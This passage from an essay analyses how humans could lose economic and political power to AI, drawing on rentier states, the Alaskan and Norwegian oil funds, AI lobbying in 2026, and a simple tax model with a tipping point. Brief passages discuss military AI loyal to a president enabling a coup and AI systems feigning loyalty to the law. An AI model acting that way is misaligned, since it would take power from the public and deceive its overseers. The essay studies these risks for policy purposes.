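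Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence over one is useful for gaining influence over the others, whether or not people benefit. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise spend its profits on weakening the rules that limit those profits, and then have more to spend. This can happen without anyone planning to seize power, as long as companies, voters and governments keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time.

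For redistribution, the most important step in the argument is what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden. If the state taxes AI to replace people's lost wages, it repairs the economic loss, but people then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them for its revenue. A worker can strike, but someone who lives on a public payment has nothing comparable to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect legal limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to get around a limit also grows with the profit it prevents.

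*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence, although a society in upheaval might slow that progress. Some workers have already resisted automation. Dorrell describes American dockworkers who won protections against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they wanted, and Hollywood writers who won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. But both groups won because their employers still needed them. This supports the paper's claim that people have influence because others need their work, but it doesn't show what would happen once nobody needed it.

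### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example. A government with enough oil revenue can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in many ways, so Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as its resource income rose. In general it did not, and some of their results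 suggested that it became slightly more democratic.

Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until governments took over the industry in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after those takeovers. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei reported in 2016 that resource windfalls made many autocracies more autocratic but had no effect on the political systems of democracies.

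So oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it destroys established democracies. That is mildly encouraging for people who live in a democracy when AI revenue arrives. However, oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and most oil democracies also tax wages. A state that got its revenue from AI and used AI for policing would depend on its citizens far less than any country in these studies.

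Not all rentier states leave their people poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that give their citizens public jobs and subsidies, although Irwin and colleagues list them with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The main thing Saudi and Omani citizens lack is a way to replace their rulers. The payments could therefore be generous for decades and still depend on decisions that the recipients cannot influence.

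The Gulf also shows that people can be needed without having political power, because work gives them influence only if they can organise and withhold their labour. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the private-sector work, yet they have almost no political rights.

### The Alaskan and Norwegian funds

Alaska and Norway both decided how to share their oil wealth before most of it arrived. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. An ordinary law sets the dividend at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years.

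The principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund has survived, but legislators no longer follow the dividend formula. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, which left each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend in each budget and can ignore the formula. In 2025 they paid each resident $1,000, though the formula would have given well over $3,000. The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, which then bought more than three times as much.

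Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, so the dividend had to compete with schools and other services for funding, and the state's own legislators chose to cut it rather than bring the tax back. A tax on AI could erode in the same way while people still held all the political power.

Norway created its fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. In 2001, its politicians agreed that the government should spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political guideline without constitutional protection, and it allows extra spending in a crisis, as in the 2020 pandemic. Governments of the left and the right have still largely kept to it, and the fund has grown to about $2 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant.

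Constitutional protection therefore helps but isn't essential. Norwegians kept paying high taxes, so their government never had to choose between the fund and schools. The fund's money also goes into the general budget, where no single payment is easy to cut. But neither fund shows what happens when the beneficiaries lose power, because Alaskans and Norwegians could vote out their governments the whole time.

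### Who pays to influence the rules

In the 2026 American midterm elections, AI money went to both supporters and opponents of regulation. The network Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter ones and has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

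Anthropic itself has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the network, on condition that nobody uses the money to influence elections. The group's priorities include more transparency from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no federal ban on state AI laws without a strong national standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

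The results do not suggest that money simply buys AI policy. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Its most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race and afterwards largely avoided contested seats. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

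The victory over Bores also had drawbacks. Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against this kind of spending. By election day, two thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who won by campaigning against data centres. It also notes that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

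Lobbying attracts less attention than elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on it in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their filings total $5.8 million, but a watchdog group puts the figure at $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter. OpenAI also discussed protections that would let competitors share information without breaking antitrust law, which a coordinated slowdown might require.

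A company that asks for regulation may still want rules that suit it. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it should oversee, for instance by setting standards that only the largest companies can afford to meet. But the split between the two networks still matters, because the share equation treats the AI side as a single group that wants no tax. If part of the AI industry supports the rules, they can survive at a lower human share than the equation implies.

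This support has so far mainly concerned safety, and companies may be less divided about taxes on their wealth. In California, opponents of the one-time billionaire tax spent over three times as much as the two AI networks combined. AI companies could also spend far more than they do now. At its July rate, Anthropic's revenue is $65 billion a year, and one per cent of that is $650 million, more than five times what the two networks spent.

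They also need less influence to block a law than voters need to pass one. A bill must get through both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. These obstacles favour existing rules. Today they help opponents of an AI tax, but they would also protect a permanent tax if Congress had already passed one.

### Votes without work

Retired people produce little for the market, yet few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Law might similarly protect people who no longer work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that democracy could survive even when labour is nearly useless. They add that redistribution may become more popular, since voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

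Trammell and Patel argue against a theory that industrialisation spread democracy by giving power to large groups of workers who could easily organise. If that theory is right, people who lose their economic importance will lose their political power too. They reply that real power can come either from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy. AI may spread the second kind widely, for example by helping more people to engineer dangerous viruses. They don't want citizens to threaten anyone with a plague, but they think that with some imagination people could design a system that gives everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

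But this kind of power works only if AI-run defences cannot neutralise it, and a government would have a good excuse to disarm anyone who could start a pandemic. Human control over something AI systems need, such as power stations or chip factories, might give people similar leverage at less risk, but they would have to keep that control even when AI systems could run the plants more cheaply.

Votes and courts also depend on someone carrying out their decisions. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. With AI workers, a small group could do as much without persuading anyone. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but a president would not need human soldiers for one if his military AI systems were loyal to him instead of to the law. If people lose the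 power their labour gives them, democracy therefore requires that the armed forces, human or automated, obey whoever wins the election.

Elections also have to come often enough for voters to act in time. If the human share is 90% on one election day, four years later it is 88% with a growth gap of 5%, but 55% with a gap of 50%. If the tipping point is at 60%, voters would have to act before they saw the danger in their own lives.

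However, a legal protection need not be very strong to help. Suppose the tax has a small part that nobody can remove, in addition to the part that depends on human influence:

τ = 0.5% + 10% × h²

With a gap of 5%, the tipping point drops from 50% to about 36%, and below it the human share settles at about 14% instead of falling to zero. If the fixed part of the tax is larger than 0.625%, the tipping point disappears and the human share recovers from any level. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people can make a small part of the tax permanent.

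### AI systems that uphold the rules

If AI systems come to hold most of the power, they could also enforce the rules. The A-corps that *How to Count AIs* proposes would obey the law because they could otherwise lose their assets in court. That threat and the taxes it is meant to protect both weaken as human power declines.

Another approach is to build AI systems that obey the law even when nobody could punish them. Their loyalty would not depend on h, and if they also enforced the law against other systems, they could make up for the loss of human power. Let a be the fraction of AI resources that such systems control. If these resources count towards enforcement as much as human ones do, the tax becomes

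τ = κ × (h + a × (1 − h))

With κ = 4% and a gap of 5%, the human share falls to zero if a is zero. The share has a floor of about 17% if a is 5%, and 44% if a is 20%.

Loyal AI systems may therefore be the best protection for a human minority, but only if their share, *a*, stays constant. Obeying the law costs money, so less scrupulous systems may grow faster and reduce *a*. Developers must also pass the loyalty on to each new generation of systems and be able to tell real loyalty from pretended loyalty. These systems would also obey whatever law is in force, so if other AI companies got the tax repealed through ordinary lobbying, a law-abiding system would stop collecting it. To prevent this, either the systems must be loyal to something more basic than current law, such as a constitution that protects a human share, or the law must restrict how AI companies may influence legislation.

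### Why early rules have better prospects

A tax on AI-controlled wealth costs its payers little in total while AIs hold little wealth. When humans hold 99% of all wealth, a 2% annual tax takes 0.02% of the world's wealth each year. When humans hold half, the same tax takes 1%, so its opponents have fifty times as much to gain from repealing it and far more money to spend trying. Irwin and colleagues similarly urge governments to tax AI before governments lose the incentive to do so.

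With a tipping point, a delay can also determine the outcome. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, the growth-rate gap is 5%, and there is no tax. If they introduce the tax of 10% × h² after 80 years, they still hold 64%, and their share recovers. If they wait 100 years, they hold 40%, and the same tax doesn't stop their share from falling. A large enough one-time transfer could lift them back above 50%, but it would have to come from the side that by then holds most of the wealth.

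A drawback of acting early is that lawmakers don't yet know who will receive the income from AI. If they wrote a token tax into the constitution, they might later find that AI income had moved to the owners of hardware. Lawmakers could instead entrench a goal, such as a public fund that always owns a tenth of all capital, and let their successors choose the taxes that pay for it. But this would give those successors some of the freedom that Alaska's legislators used to cut the dividend, so the constitution would also need a fallback in case they fall short, such as requiring companies to issue new shares to the fund automatically.
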